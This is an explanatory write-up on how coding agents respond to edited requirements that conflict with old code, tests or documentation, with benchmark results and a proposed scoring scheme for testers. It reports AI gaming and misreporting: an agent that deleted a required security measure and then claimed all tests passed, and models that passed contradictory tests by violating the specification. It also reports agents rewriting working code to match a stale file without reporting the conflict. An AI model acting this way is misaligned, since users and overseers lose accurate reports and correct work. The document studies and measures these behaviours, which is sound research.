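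After submitting their programs, the participants received a new requirement. For the meeting program, it was that Friday meetings must not start after 15:00.

| Written specification | Hidden tests failed at first, of 33 | Submissions that later failed a test they had passed | Average number of such tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.54 | 2 of 24 | 0.08 |
| Basic template | 19.67 | 2 of 24 | 0.38 |
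| Detailed template | 11.38 | 4 of 24 | 0.17 |

The detailed template cut the initial failures by 47.2%. But the hidden tests also enforced "plausible domain rules" that the description didn't state, so some failures came from different assumptions about unwritten requirements. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

After the change, the differences between groups were too small to rule out chance. Onagh and Nayebi call the later failures regressions, but these could also be stale behaviour, because the expected result changed wherever the Friday rule changed the right answer. A program that ignored the rule would then fail a test it had passed before. Two small tasks and an old chat model are limited evidence about today's agents.

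More detail in a prompt doesn't always help. In April 2026, *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* reported results for ten models on tasks with one requirement removed and the tests unchanged. Scores fell by an average of 11.8 points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench, whose longer problems repeat much of their information in examples and format rules. The small LiveCodeBench drop was the net result of many changes in both directions. Removing a requirement turned about 29 failures per model into passes and 39 passes into failures.

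One problem asks for the shortest journey that visits every city in a road network. The answer is twice the total length of the roads, minus the length of the longest path, but a model subtracted the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. When the researchers deleted the upper limit on road lengths, the model used the right method. They suggest that the limit prompted the model to use a familiar shortcut.

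The paper identifies 47 LiveCodeBench problems on which at least two models improved and none got worse when the text became vaguer or lost a requirement. Chance could explain much of this overlap. With vaguer wording, two or more models improved on 69 problems, compared with about 58 expected if each model's improvements had fallen on random problems. With a requirement removed, the count was 27, compared with about 31 expected. Both counts are from before the researchers excluded problems on which another model got worse.

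Names left over from the old requirement can also cue the old behaviour. On HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost 3.1 points with a vaguer description and another 9.1 with vaguer names in the code as well. If an edit to the requirement reverses a sort but the function is still called `sort_ascending`, the agent has two conflicting instructions.

### Tests and documents that disagree with the new rule

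A repository's tests and help pages may still contain the old rule, so the agent has to decide which source has authority. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) treats the task description as authoritative and assumes that the code and tests may be wrong. This is reasonable because, in one task with a deliberately corrupted test, an agent deleted a security measure that the description had told it to preserve, then reported that all tests passed.

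Their tool looks for such conflicts before an agent starts work. A model turns the description into a formal specification without access to the tests, and a separate run translates the tests. The proof checker Lean then checks whether the two contradict each other. On 349 SWE-bench tasks with corrupted tests, the tool detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts, depending on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly cleared 8.1% of the corrupted tasks, compared with 39.8% when the same model judged them directly. It also wrongly flagged 6.0% of sound tasks.

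The tool can also return "inconclusive". That is the right verdict for 51 of the 349 tasks, because the issue never specifies the behaviour that the corrupted test checks. An edited rule such as "Large orders ship free" is underspecified in the same way, because it doesn't say how large an order must be.

Agents don't always follow the description when it conflicts with another source, and a single instruction can change which source they follow. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol followed the outdated instruction file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs, and in 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file.

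The researchers then added a sentence to the user's own settings, instructing the agents to follow existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. With this instruction, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices and reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

A patch that keeps the old behaviour can be correct if the user's settings give existing code priority over project documentation. Suppose a shop's new rule, "over 50", appears only in that documentation. An agent that keeps `total >= 50` is then doing what the user told it to do.

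### An edit that looks like a mistake

Suppose the rule changes from "Orders over 50 ship free" to "Orders under 50 ship free". Few shops would want this, so an agent might reasonably suspect a mistake. Its best response depends on how likely a mistake is and on the downsides of each response.

Suppose the user loses 60 minutes if the agent silently delivers the wrong program, and answering a question takes three. If the agent reports its choice, the user spends one minute reading the report and another ten reversing the choice if it was wrong. If *p* is the chance that the edit is a mistake, the user's expected loss in minutes is 60*p* when the agent follows the edit silently, 1 + 10*p* when it follows the edit and reports it, and 3 when it asks. If the agent keeps the old rule instead, 1 − *p* replaces *p* in the first two formulas.

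| Chance that the edit is a mistake | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Follow |
| 2% to 20% | Follow and report |
| 20% to 80% | Ask |
| 80% to 98% | Keep the old rule and report |
| Above 98% | Keep the old rule |

Keeping the old rule silently makes sense only when the edit is almost certainly a mistake, though the exact limits depend on the invented penalties. An agent that suspects a mistake should normally mention it.

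Edits that ask for something unusual help testers separate recall from convention, but they are also the most likely to look like mistakes. Giving a short reason for the requirement in both versions of the task can help. For example, if the ticket explains that parcels worth 50 or more need an insured courier, "under 50" no longer looks odd.

### A change that would break other programs

A clear edit can still have consequences that the user overlooked. Suppose the edit requires the shop's order numbers to change from numbers to text, and other companies' software reads them through the shop's *public interface*, the part of a program that outside code may use. Following the edit could break that software, so a careful agent might keep the old function and add a new one that returns text.

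A patch may leave the old function unchanged and add the new behaviour elsewhere. A test that calls the old function would then mark the patch as stale, but the patch is wrong only if the task requires the old function itself to change.

The Friday rule from Onagh and Nayebi's experiment raises a similar problem. The task description lists the day's events and the length of the meeting as inputs, but no date. These inputs don't show whether the day is a Friday, and adding a required input for that would break every existing call. An optional input would keep those calls working, but the program still couldn't apply the rule to them.

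### Do agents notice conflicts?

In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and instead changed the code in a way that conflicted with it. While an agent worked on an issue from SWE-bench Verified, a simulated user edited the relevant code, typically changing about seven lines, and sent a message about the edit. The researchers checked that the developer's fix no longer passed on top of the edit, so the agent had to change or remove the user's code.

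Nine models attempted 200 tasks three times with the edits and three times without. For the tasks that a model solved in most runs without the edits, the last column gives the share that it also solved in most runs with them.

| Model | Without edits | With edits | Change in points | Solved tasks retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 | 96.0% |
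| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 | 83.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 | 90.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 | 87.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 | 81.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 | 60.8% |

The average loss was 7.7 points. Interruption alone doesn't explain it, because harmless edits lowered the average score of seven of these models by only 0.1 points, while conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2. The message made little difference either. When the researchers made the edits silently, the scores of the four models they tested changed by at most 2.5 points, and not always in the same direction.

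Tan and colleagues also examined runs in which a model failed a task with the user's edits but had solved it without them. The user's conflicting code was still active at the end of 63.3% of these runs, compared with 17.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus revised or removed the user's edit in 79.3% of its failures, but often replaced it with other incorrect code. MiniMax M2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro revised or removed the edit in fewer than one in five of their failures.

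An agent that keeps the user's code may have noticed the conflict and deferred to the user, which is defensible because the edit was the user's most recent action. The hidden tests check for the behaviour described in the issue, so they count deference as a failure. Asking the user whether to follow the code or the issue would have been sensible, but the benchmark gives no credit for it.

### Scoring the four responses

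If an agent asks about the shipping rule instead of writing a patch, the repository still contains `total >= 50` and passes all the old tests. An ordinary test suite can't detect the question, so the result may look the same as a stale solution. The tester should therefore record "no patch, asked a question" separately.

| Response | Clear edit | Conflict, with a stated priority | Conflict, with no stated priority |
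|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the edit | Correct | Correct if the edit has priority | Record the choice, but don't score it as right or wrong |
| Keep the old behaviour | Stale solution | Stale solution if the edit has priority | Record the choice, but don't call it stale |
| Ask | Count an unnecessary question, answer it and score the final program | The same | Credit a relevant question, answer it and score the final program |
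| Follow the edit and report the conflict | Correct program, but count a false report | Correct if the edit has priority, with credit for the report | Credit the report, but don't score the choice |

(If the old source has priority instead, keeping the old behaviour is correct and following the edit is the error.)

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, provide a way to score questions. Each of their tasks contains three to five gaps or conflicts that the agent must resolve by asking, and 22% of these are contradictions. *Precision* is the share of questions that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of gaps that the agent resolves. The score combines them:

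Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. In April 2026, the four models tested did badly. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% of the software tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but 9.4% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% to 1.3%.

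Trinh and colleagues only use gaps that an agent can't fill by guessing. A conflict between "over 50" and "50 or more" has just two resolutions, so an agent that guesses without asking is right half the time. A tester can still use such a conflict by having the simulated user answer "over 50" in half of the runs and "50 or more" in the other half. An agent that asks and follows the answer can pass every run, while one that always makes the same guess will pass only half.

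How directly an agent asks also matters. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), the user wanted to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder immediately asked whether this meant sorting and in which order, while Qwen2.5-Coder took three turns to get to the order. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ID without asking. *CONTRA* (2026) includes a score that gives less credit for key questions asked in later turns, and notes that agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions.

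Reports need a standard too, or an agent could earn credit by ending every reply with a vague warning. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) requires judges who blame a failed test on a contradictory specification to quote the misleading sentence exactly and give the program output that conflicts with it. A similar rule could require an agent to identify the two conflicting passages and an input for which they specify different behaviour.

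The agent also has to be told that it may stop. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models tests that contradicted the written specification and measured how often the models passed by violating the specification. GPT-5 did so on 92% of short problems with a loose prompt, but on only 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and explain any faulty tests. On repository tasks, an option to flag the problem for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

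### Making a stale solution clearly wrong

To measure responsiveness, a tester should remove every competing statement of the old rule that the agent could reasonably trust, including those in examples, function names, comments, instruction files and visible tests. If some must stay to keep the test realistic, the task must state which source takes priority. When Zhu and colleagues put a rule with explicit priority into the instruction files of four open-source projects, the number of runs that followed it and passed the tests rose from 0 to 117 out of 120.

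The priority statement should appear in both the original and the edited task, because adding it only to the edited one would draw attention to the change. The task should also specify which functions must change and which existing calls must keep working. For the shop, the edited ticket might read:

> Orders over 50 ship free. This ticket takes priority over existing code, tests and help pages, so update any that disagree. Keep the names and inputs of existing functions. If anything here is unclear, stop and ask.

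The original ticket would be identical except for the phrase "Orders of 50 or more". The two readers in the acceptance checklist should see the repository and any instruction files as well as the ticket, since any of them may contain a conflict. If both readers conclude that an order of exactly 50 must incur a delivery charge, there is no good defence for an agent silently keeping `total >= 50`.
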